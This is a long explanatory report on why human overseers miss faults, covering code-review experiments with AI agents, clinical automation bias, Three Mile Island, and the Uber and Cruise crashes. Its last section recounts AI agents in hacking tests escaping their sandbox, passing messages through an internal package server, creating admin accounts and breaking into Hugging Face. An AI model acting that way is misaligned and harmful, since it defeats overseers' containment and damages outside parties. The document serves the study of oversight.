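A participant could easily check this program and miss the fault. If the example supplied with the task contains no refund, the program gets it right. The program also handles a cancelled charge correctly, so testing cancellations wouldn't reveal the fault. Asking the agent to "check the code" doesn't direct it to refunds either. To expose the fault, a participant had to test a charge together with an equal refund, or read the lines that deal with refunds.

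The billing fault was the easiest of the six, and 9 of the 12 participants who faced it fixed it. The hardest was in a program meant to merge overlapping classes in a room's timetable. It also merged back-to-back classes, so a class ending at 10:00 became part of the one starting at 10:00. Only 1 of 12 participants fixed that fault. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose.

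### From checking to fixing

Dissanayake and colleagues tracked how far participants got in each of the 71 cases. In 65 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required automated check. In 40, they examined a risk that followed from the task's requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could reveal the fault. They recognised the fault in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more without a targeted test, at least one by reading the code.

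| How the case ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a generic way | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that was not the fault | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but did not fix it | 4 |
| Recognised the fault through a targeted check and fixed it | 26 |
| Fixed the fault by another route | 2 |

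Generic checks account for more than half of the 43 failures. One participant ran the test cases and the required check and assumed the code was correct when both passed, like the developers who took passing tests as proof. Another mostly copied the task's instructions to the agent and asked it to handle unusual inputs. A third had the agent write tests and then ran them. All three tried to check the code, but they may not have worked out what might be wrong with it.

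One participant, however, noticed that the supplied example never tested the requirement that capital letters should make no difference. The participant tested it and saw the program fail.

In five cases, the participant had evidence of the fault on the screen but did not realize what it meant. They may have explained it away, as the student pilot did with the runways, or misunderstood what the program was supposed to do. The logs don't show which happened in each case.

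Telling a generic check from a relevant one also takes judgement. A second researcher independently coded about a quarter of the participants' messages and tests and agreed with the first on 75% of them. Different coders could produce somewhat different counts, though probably not different enough to change the order of the largest groups.

### What a passed check is worth

How much a passed check should reassure someone depends on whether it is diagnostic evidence, that is, whether a pass is less likely when there is a fault. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

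posterior odds of a fault = prior odds of a fault × P(pass | fault) / P(pass | no fault)

The prior odds are the odds of a fault before the check, and the posterior odds are the odds after a pass. P(pass | fault) and P(pass | no fault) are the probabilities that the check passes with and without a fault. If the check would pass in either case, both probabilities are 1, so a pass leaves the odds of a fault unchanged.

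The design of the experiment supplies the numbers for a worked case. A third of the agent's programs were correct, a third had a silent fault and a third had a visible one. Before any check, the odds of a fault are 2 to 1. All the correct programs pass the required check, but only half of the faulty ones do. The odds after a pass are therefore 2 × 0.5 / 1 = 1, or 1 to 1. The check has done something useful by ruling out the visible faults, but there is still a 50% chance of a silent one. (Participants didn't know these proportions, so they could not have done this sum.)

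Suppose a participant with the billing program now runs an example that contains no refunds. The program passes whether or not it ignores refunds, so the odds of the fault are still 1 × 1 / 1 = 1. Even if she runs the example ten times, the chance of the fault will still be 50%.

If she instead tests a $50 charge with a $50 refund, a correct program returns zero and the faulty one returns $50. P(pass | fault) is now 0, so a pass rules out this fault if she reads the result correctly. In the experiment, participants misread revealing evidence in 5 of 35 cases, or 1 in 7. If she has the same chance of mistaking a failure for a pass, and never rejects a correct program, the odds of a fault after an apparent pass are 1 to 7. The chance of a fault falls from 50% to 12.5%, a much larger drop than ten runs of the other example could achieve.

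A check can therefore provide strong evidence about one fault and little or none about another. In the customer-records example, sensible merges in a trial run are good evidence about the matching rule but almost none about the billing login, because the merges would look the same either way.

By Bayes' rule, a reviewer's approval is strong evidence that work is correct only if the reviewer is much more likely to approve correct work than incorrect work. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers were about 0.7 times as likely to approve an incorrect assertion as a correct one, so their approval was weak evidence that an assertion was correct.

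An agent's report that it has checked its own work can also be weak evidence. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents on command-line tasks. The agents tried to verify a complete solution more than 99% of the time. The errors their checks reported were real about 93% of the time, but many wrong solutions passed the checks. An operator should therefore trust a reported error more than a report that the work is correct. Even a reported error might remain in the final work, because the agents fixed only about half of the errors they correctly found.

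### Confidence, skill and experience

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. They gave a 4 or a 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where a silent fault remained. In the first three tasks, average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the fault (4.30) than when they hadn't (4.12). The average was 4.08 on the timetable program, where all but one person failed.

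Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and these ratings were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one of their two silent faults and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. Comparing ratings between people was less useful, because people who generally gave high ratings did not check more than others.

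The ratings may partly reflect success, since someone who has just found and repaired a fault has good reason to feel thorough. But they suggest that "how much did you check?" is a better question to ask an operator than "are you sure?"

Better displays may not correct overconfidence, and one increased it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors when they were shown a long list of the agent's steps. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully affect their accuracy.

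Skill did make a difference in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, where beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the trend across all 36 people is statistically significant.

By contrast, people who often gave AI agents tasks with several steps were no better at fixing faults than people who rarely did. The study had only 36 participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit, but the result is what one would expect from Kahneman and Klein's condition about feedback.

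### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues also wanted to know whether seeing the agent fail would make people more careful. In interviews before the experiment, one person said an AI system's invented citation had "snapped" them back into checking.

Participants fixed roughly four in ten silent faults, whether these came before or after the visible failure in the same set of tasks. Among the faults that came after it, timing seemed to matter. Participants fixed 12 of 24 when the silent fault came immediately after the visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and it remained after the researchers allowed for differences in task difficulty.

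The researchers call this suggestive because the second group contained only six people. If a failure makes people alert and the alertness then wears off, they should return to their usual rate of about four in ten. These six people did much worse than that for no clear reason, so chance may well have exaggerated the drop.

More encouragingly, participants improved after the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had performed. They fixed 10 of 36 silent faults in the first three tasks and 18 of 35 in the last three. They did extra checking in about 92% of cases both times, but the rate at which they recognised the fault rose from 31% to 54%.

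One participant had felt good about all three solutions, but after learning that one had failed, suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly from then on. The participant had reframed the job from confirming that the code worked to finding what was wrong with it. Other participants may have just become more practised, and the researchers can't separate practice from reframing. The share of checks that were relevant to the task also rose, from 50% to 63%, but this could easily be due to chance. Average confidence hardly changed.

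### Radiologists and the gorilla

Long before these experiments, psychologists had shown that experts told to search for one thing can miss something else they are looking straight at. In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe published the best-known demonstration in medicine. They asked 24 radiologists to look through five sets of chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be an early sign of cancer. In the last set, they inserted a picture of a gorilla about 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 did not notice it, although an eye tracker showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at it.

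Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, which means failing to see something in plain view because one's attention is on something else. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, since these were specialists doing a familiar job, and so is laziness, since they were searching the scans that contained the gorilla. They were looking for small, pale, round spots, which the gorilla did not resemble.

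*Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a later review, covers five radiology studies of this kind. Some used unexpected findings that, unlike a gorilla, would matter to a patient, such as a large breast mass. The review also notes that finding one abnormality can make radiologists less likely to notice others. Similarly, an operator who has just found a bad matching rule in a script may be less likely to notice a problem when she reaches the billing login.

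The radiology study also shows why it is risky to judge oversight by where people look. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' eye movements with smart glasses and found no reliable difference between the faults people fixed and the ones they missed. Heart rate and breathing did not distinguish them either. In the keyboard and mouse recordings, the clearest difference was that people who fixed a fault spent a larger share of their time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking.

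The radiologists didn't notice the gorilla at all, whereas the operator in the customer-records example reads the billing login but asks the wrong question about it. Highlighting the gorilla on the screen might have helped the radiologists see it. Highlighting the login would help the operator only if it also made her wonder whether the login belonged there.

### Doctors with faulty advice

Researchers have long studied automation bias outside programming. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of automation bias in doctors using ChatGPT-4o. The researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate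 errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

The abstract of *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which doctors who received sound AI recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some faulty ones scored 73.3%. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. Using the advice was optional, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted it.

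The trial shows that faulty advice leads to worse diagnoses than sound advice, even among doctors who have been taught to be critical. It doesn't show how much of the gap is due to automation bias, because neither group worked without AI. Some of the gap could exist because sound advice helped one group, rather than because faulty advice misled the other. The trial also doesn't show what the doctors checked. A wrong diagnosis can fit most of a patient's symptoms, so a doctor who asks only whether it fits might approve it even after careful thought.

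Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) come closer to observing the check itself in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI system that cited its sources. Before giving a final answer, the physicians judged whether each source supported the system's answer. The researchers told them to judge this separately from whether the answer was correct. With the system's help, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

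The physicians did much worse when a wrong answer seemed to have support. Among cases where they had been right on their own and the system was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 when they saw no supporting source, but in only 8 of 23 when they saw one. A source can support an answer that is wrong for the patient, for example by correctly recommending a drug for a condition the patient doesn't have.

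Checking the sources was still worthwhile, though a supporting source was far from proof that an answer was right. The system was wrong on 1 in 8 of the 192 questions that three physicians had rated, and on about 1 in 14 of those where most of the raters found a supporting source.

Deferring to a supported answer was also reasonable. In 144 cases, the physician saw a supporting source and either the physician or the system, but not both, was initially right. The system was right in 121 of these, so a physician who always deferred would have been right 84% of the time. Some of the 15 correct answers that physicians gave up were therefore lost by following a policy that usually worked, and it would be unfair to attribute them all to bias. The numbers are also small, and the physicians' judgements about the sources were not random, since someone already inclined to believe an answer may be quicker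 to see support for it.

### Misframing, low effort or lack of skill?

People can miss a fault because they ask the wrong question, don't try hard enough or lack the skill to find it. The 43 failures in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment give a rough idea of how much misframing might explain. In five, the participant clearly checked for the wrong thing, testing a real risk that had nothing to do with the fault. Six participants did only the required check, which looks more like low effort, and four recognised the fault but could not fix it, which looks like lack of skill.

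The other 28 failures are ambiguous. Someone who reran the supplied example may have believed it tested everything important or may have wanted to finish. Someone who misread the evidence may have misframed the task or not understood the code. Misframing therefore contributed to between 5 and 33 of the 43 failures, and the experiment doesn't narrow the range much further.

There is good evidence that effort matters. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the faults, so the difference exaggerates the benefit of trying harder. But one participant admitted that the tasks felt unimportant and not worth much effort, and someone interviewed before the experiment called accepting unchecked work a problem of discipline rather than awareness.

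Larger studies also suggest that oversight depends on how much effort people put into checking. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. They accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct any error they flagged. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited online workers with no stake in the task, while all four that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited their work. The survey suggests that many participants in this research had no incentive to review the advice properly.

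Beck and colleagues offered some participants a bonus for good performance, but it had no consistent effect. This suggests that low effort was not the whole explanation, although the bonus may have been too small. Participants' attitudes towards AI a week before the task were a better predictor of performance. Sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts, perhaps because people who expect errors are more likely to look for them. Scepticism would then be partly a way of framing the task, although the researchers measured attitudes and did not change them.

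Skill only partly protects people from accepting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at each experience level rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. An operator who had seen thirty harmless permission prompts would have a similar reason.

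The size of these effects varies a lot. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted these less on average than the correct ones. The same paper cites a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice of any kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

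The best evidence for misframing may be the difference between the easiest and hardest faults in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Participants spent an average of 6.1 minutes on the faulty billing program and 8.7 minutes on the faulty timetable, yet 75% fixed the billing program and only 8% fixed the timetable. Low effort can't easily explain why they did so much worse on the task that took them longer. Lack of skill is not an obvious explanation either, because the timetable fault is a single wrong symbol and can be tested with only two classes. Most people know that a refund reduces a bill, so they think to check that it does, but fewer will think to check what happens when one class ends just as another begins.

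This comparison is based on only 12 people per task, and the timetable program may have been harder to understand for other reasons. An experiment could test whether framing was the cause by giving everyone the same time, pay and faulty code, but telling only half of them which requirement to check. If the people with the hint found most of the faults, the others must have had enough time and skill but not known what to check. If the hint made little difference, better framing would not be enough, and overseers would need more training in reading code.

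## What do accidents at a nuclear plant and with self-driving cars show?

Nobody was hurt when the programmers in those experiments missed a fault, and the researchers knew where every fault was. In real accidents, overseers have held on to a wrong frame for hours or months, and people have died. Investigators can't rerun an accident to see whether a different frame would have prevented it, but they can often work out what the overseers saw and how they responded.

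### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania thought a reactor had too much cooling water when it was running short. They cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted.

In a reactor like this one, water carries heat away from the core under such high pressure that it doesn't boil. A connected tank, the pressurizer, holds water with a cushion of steam on top that absorbs changes in pressure. If water fills the tank, the cushion disappears and a surge in pressure could damage the pipes. The operators' training had stressed that they must not let the tank fill. They also used the water level in the tank to judge how much water the whole system held, because no instrument measured the level in the reactor itself.

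At about 4 a.m., a fault elsewhere in the plant made the pressure rise, and a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opened to let out steam. It should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. The valve's light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open. When the signal stopped, the light went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

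Emergency pumps started automatically and sent more water into the system. The level in the pressurizer rose quickly, so the operators concluded that the system was filling up. Within about five minutes, they had shut down one pump and greatly reduced the flow from the other.

The operators had read the gauge correctly. But steam was escaping through the open valve at the top of the tank, and as the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system began to boil. The bubbles pushed water up into the tank, so it looked full while the reactor was losing water.

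The falling pressure was strong evidence against the operators' frame, because pumping water into a nearly full system should raise the pressure. The operators also checked the temperature of the pipe that carries steam away from the relief valve. It reached 285°F, and the plant's emergency procedure listed anything above 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, later testified that the pipe was often hot because a valve had been leaking slightly before the accident, and that he expected the pipe to take time to cool after the relief valve had opened. Both explanations were reasonable, but together they allowed the crew to keep a frame they should have abandoned when they saw the temperature, which makes this a good example of fixation.

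Around 6 a.m., a supervisor arriving for the next shift looked at the readings and suspected that the relief valve was leaking. The crew closed a backup valve on the same line, and the pressure began to recover. By then the relief valve had been open for about two hours and 20 minutes, and more than 30,000 gallons of water had escaped.

Accounts differ on whether closing the backup valve was his idea or followed a telephone question from an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer. Either way, the idea came from someone who hadn't watched the light go out or helped cut the water, and so had less to explain away. But a fresh view wasn't always enough to find the cause. A technical manager who had come in before 5 a.m. found it very strange that the level was high while the pressure was low, yet he didn't trace this to the valve.

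The operators' frame was still partly wrong after the valve was closed. They didn't realise how much water the reactor had lost, and they didn't restore the full emergency flow straight away.

A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny investigated the accident. According to Physics Today, the commission found that "inappropriate operator action" was the major factor in turning the incident into a serious accident, but that the operators were not entirely to blame. This seems fair, since they had learned in training to fear a full pressurizer and the panel's signal about the valve was misleading.

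### Uber's test car in Tempe

The operators at Three Mile Island were watching their instruments closely, but the woman supervising a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018 was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The following timeline is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

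| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detect Herzberg |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, and an attentive driver would now have Herzberg in view |
| 1.2 | The software calculates that a collision is imminent but holds off braking for one second |
| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the car plans to slow down gradually |
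| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer away |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and ignored her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it couldn't predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay to prevent hard braking for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over.

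The operator was wrong about what she had been doing. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. But the tablet recorded no input at that time, and a streaming service's records showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. Video from inside the car showed her looking down for 34% of the time it was moving. On the first lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the crash later happened.

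Her beliefs about the car are harder to establish. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If she expected a warning whenever she had to take over, that episode would have supported her expectation, although it was also a reminder that the system could fail. She had other reasons not to rely on the car, since her training had covered jaywalkers and she told investigators that she routinely encountered them. She may also have had no mistaken belief about the car and taken a risk because she was bored.

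The NTSB attributes her distraction to automation complacency, which means poor monitoring of a system that rarely fails. Complacency is closely related to the out-of-the-loop problem. The term describes her behaviour well, but we can't tell from it which of these explanations is right.

Uber's own frame is easier to see. The company oversaw its operators as well as its cars, and it assumed that an attentive operator would notice a hazard and take over in time. The operator had to watch the road and the system's behaviour, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, note unusual events on the tablet, and intervene in an emergency.

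Until autumn 2017, two people shared this work, one sitting behind the wheel and the other making notes on a laptop. After Uber installed tablets that made note-taking easier, it gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, including General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people.

The NTSB points out that a second person could spot a hazard and remind the driver of her responsibilities. These functions mattered even if they weren't in the job description, and Uber lost them when it removed the second operator. That change made sense if the second person was there to take notes, but it also meant the remaining operator occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

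Uber had some evidence that its arrangement worked. Its operators completed at least three weeks of training and had to pass written and driving tests. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while in autonomous mode, and in 33 of these another vehicle hit the test car. The operator in the Tempe crash had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

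But Uber had also caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest. It could have treated these cases as a sign that operators in this job could not be relied on to pay attention. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of this operator before the crash. Her clean record was therefore weak evidence that she had been paying attention, because she could easily have had one even if she hadn't.

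The assumption of an attentive operator mattered even more because Uber disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. It did so partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the built-in system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real figure might be lower.

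The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address their complacency as contributing factors. Uber had no safety division at the time, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, without experience in safety management.

Until Herzberg's death, Uber assumed that its operators would pay attention. When it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It also installed cameras that alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away from the road for several seconds.

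### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which also hit her. Fortune (2024) reports that the taxi stopped but wrongly classified the event as a side-impact collision. It then began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet and severely injuring her.

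In the Cruise accident, the company's staff were the ones who needed to revise their frame. They had to work out what their car had done and tell the authorities. Their first account was that another driver had caused the initial collision, which was true. Some media reports had blamed the Cruise car for it, so the staff also had an error to correct.

Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. The next day, Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review what had happened. The firm examined more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) then filed the firm's report with another regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission.

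The review found that Cruise's leaders were discussing the dragging by the morning of 3 October. More than 100 employees knew about it before the company met that day with the San Francisco mayor's office, the DMV and the federal road safety agency, NHTSA. Some of those employees briefed the officials.

Cruise had the decisive evidence within hours. The crew at Three Mile Island had explained away the hot pipe, but Cruise's staff accepted that the dragging had happened. This didn't change what they thought they needed to tell people. According to the review, Cruise's leaders had a "myopic focus" on correcting the story about who had caused the collision, which shaped how they communicated with the government.

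Someone whose task is to correct that story will care most about what the Nissan did. But a regulator deciding whether driverless cars are safe needs to know why Cruise's car drove off with a person underneath it, since other cars running the same software might do the same. Cruise's staff could get every detail about the Nissan right and still leave out the fact regulators most needed.

In the meetings on 3 October, the staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole accident and let the "video speak for itself". They assumed officials would ask about the dragging after seeing it. But in three of the meetings, connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly and in full, and the staff didn't mention the dragging aloud. Another Fortune (2024) article reports that Cruise at first thought it had shown California regulators the dragging and later discovered that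 they hadn't seen it.

Officials who had just watched a car drag a woman 20 feet would probably have asked about it, so if none did, Cruise's staff had good reason to suspect that the video hadn't come through. The staff could have settled the matter in one sentence by telling the officials that the car had moved again after the first impact.

Cruise employees told the reviewers that the video played without trouble when they showed it to the city's police, fire and transport agencies the same day, and that they discussed the dragging fully with those agencies. They also pointed out that NHTSA received a copy of the full video within hours of its meeting.

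The media received a shorter video that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* reports the review's finding that the company didn't update its press statement after learning of the dragging. Cruise's leaders conceded that they never told the media about the dragging, but said they thought they owed the media less than they owed regulators.

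Regulators gave a harsher account. The DMV said Cruise had shown it only part of the video and that the department had learned of the dragging from another agency. According to InsideEVs, the Public Utilities Commission alleged that Cruise had originally withheld information about the dragging and had given the commission no video. Cruise employees said the commission had declined an offer to see the video.

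A simpler explanation than misframing is that Cruise hid the dragging to protect itself. The reviewers concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators in these meetings. But they didn't interview any regulators, and a forensic examination couldn't determine for certain which video Cruise had shown the DMV. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) also notes that the reviewing firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and that the report doesn't cover General Motors' internal discussions.

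Later events make the innocent explanation less convincing, at least for the company's written reports. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. A narrow frame and a wish to look good can also reinforce each other, since people who want to believe that the other driver was entirely to blame have less reason to ask what else a regulator might need to know. The case is therefore good evidence that a true first account can crowd out a more important fact, though it does little to show that this happened innocently.

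### Hindsight

Anyone reading about these accidents knows which cue mattered, and that can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was once you know it. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who were told how a historical episode ended considered that ending more likely than people who weren't told, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

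Hindsight makes the operators at Three Mile Island look worse than they should. The 285°F reading that seems like the obvious answer to a reader was one number among many for the crew, in a room where more than 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes. They had only minutes to decide what to do about the pumps, while an investigator can take an hour to compare the temperature with the procedure.

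Accident reports also leave out the occasions when the same frame was right. Uber's cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and operators may have looked away on many of those trips without consequence. This doesn't excuse looking away, but we can't estimate from three accidents how often a given frame leads to disaster.

One safeguard is to ask what a competent person could have noticed at the time, as the NTSB did for the Tempe crash. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash. It didn't assume that the operator should have seen her when the sensors did, because the car was still coming out of a curve, where drivers don't usually scan beyond their lane.

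Another is to look for people who recognised the danger before the accident. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's. Operators there also cut back the emergency water when the pressurizer level rose, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer then urged the company to warn other plants about this mistake, but the warning didn't reach Three Mile Island. This shows that the manufacturer could have foreseen the danger, not that it was obvious to a crew who had never heard of the earlier incident. Uber's 18 phone violations are similar evidence against the company, because it knew about them before the crash.

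Records made at the time are the best way to address the worry about hindsight, since the outcome can't have influenced them. At Three Mile Island, cutting the flow of emergency water made sense only if the operators believed the system had enough, so the plant's records of what they did support their later testimony. Records can also correct memories. Zewe remembered pipe temperatures of around 230°F, well below the recorded peak, and what the Uber operator said about her phone conflicted with the data. In its report, Quinn Emanuel gave particular weight to documents from the time because recollections "differ and dim".

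But records are better at showing what people did than what they thought. The video of the Uber operator shows where she was looking but not whether she trusted the car. Cruise's system recorded which employees had opened the incident database, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether those employees had looked at the photographs showing that the car had moved. Messages reveal more about what people thought, although people may write them with a manager or a lawyer in mind.

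Recordings can mislead investigators too. The Uber car's forward-facing video made the road look much darker than it was. Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before impact, which suggests that even a careful driver would have had little chance of avoiding her. But when police returned to the road at the same time of night, an officer in the car could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet away.

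If the merge script in the customer-records example damaged the billing system, the retailer's investigators would face the same difficulty. The log would show that the operator approved `merge_customers.py`, and perhaps that she opened the file first. It wouldn't show whether she missed the billing login or saw it and believed it belonged there.

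## How did safety teams read the AI agent incidents of 2026 as they unfolded?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 20 July, a week after the intrusion had ended, OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. By then, its staff had seen the agents' unusual activity several times and had let the testing continue or restart.

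OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August 2026. Like the accident records from Three Mile Island and Tempe, it covers what people did in more detail than what they thought. It is also the company's own account, written after the outcome was known.

### Signs before the intrusion

The agents were taking tests of hacking ability. In one, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve secret text called a flag. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet and away from other agents. The agents could still get software packages from an internal service called Artifactory, and some began to use it as a message board.

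In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI's report doesn't say how the team interpreted this or whom it told.

On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a group of ExploitGym agents. They worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

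The report gives no reason for this advice. It may be that people expect to see hacking in a hacking test, so an alert about it is weak evidence that the test is out of control. That would explain a relaxed response to the alert, but it does less to justify ignoring the messages, because agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another should not have been exchanging any.

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory until it stopped working. Responders investigated the next day and found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. They reported the flaw to JFrog, Artifactory's maker, on 6 July, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

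This is a good response to a software flaw, which is probably how the responders framed the problem. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant, even though responders had found the board eight days earlier.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that rebuilding Artifactory wiped the message board as a side effect. Anyone who inspected the new version before the tests resumed would have seen no messages. The responders had kept the old version's storage, so the messages were probably still there.

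If the leaders had seen the problem as agents working together, they would have wanted to know why the agents were contacting each other and whether they would find another way. Fixing the flaw did not address either question, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. That seems right, particularly for 27 June, but OpenAI is judging with hindsight. Its report doesn't give the number of other alerts staff dealt with in those weeks, so we can't tell how much these stood out.

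### From possible victim to culprit

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, lists this contact under 16 July, but OpenAI's report gives the 17th.

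OpenAI's question makes most sense if its staff thought an outsider had attacked Hugging Face and that OpenAI might be one of the victims. This is an inference, since the report doesn't record what anyone believed that day, and a routine question from one department wouldn't reveal what another suspected. Hugging Face's announcement did hint that OpenAI's own agents could be responsible. In a passage quoted by Willison, it described an attack by an AI agent and said the language model behind it was "still not known". OpenAI had been running large numbers of hacking agents that week, but other companies may have been doing the same, and OpenAI's staff believed theirs were in a sandbox.

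That belief ended on 19 July. Just after noon (UTC), OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. They now knew that the test was not contained, but according to the report, nothing at the time indicated a link to Hugging Face.

In the first hours of 20 July, they disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. They also searched files the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. The files included credentials for Hugging Face, so OpenAI contacted the company again, this time to have them cancelled.

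Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own attack. This made a connection possible but didn't prove one, because two intruders can steal the same credentials. Hugging Face then said that its investigators had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. An unrelated attacker would be very unlikely to leave both traces, so this was strong evidence that the two companies were investigating one incident.

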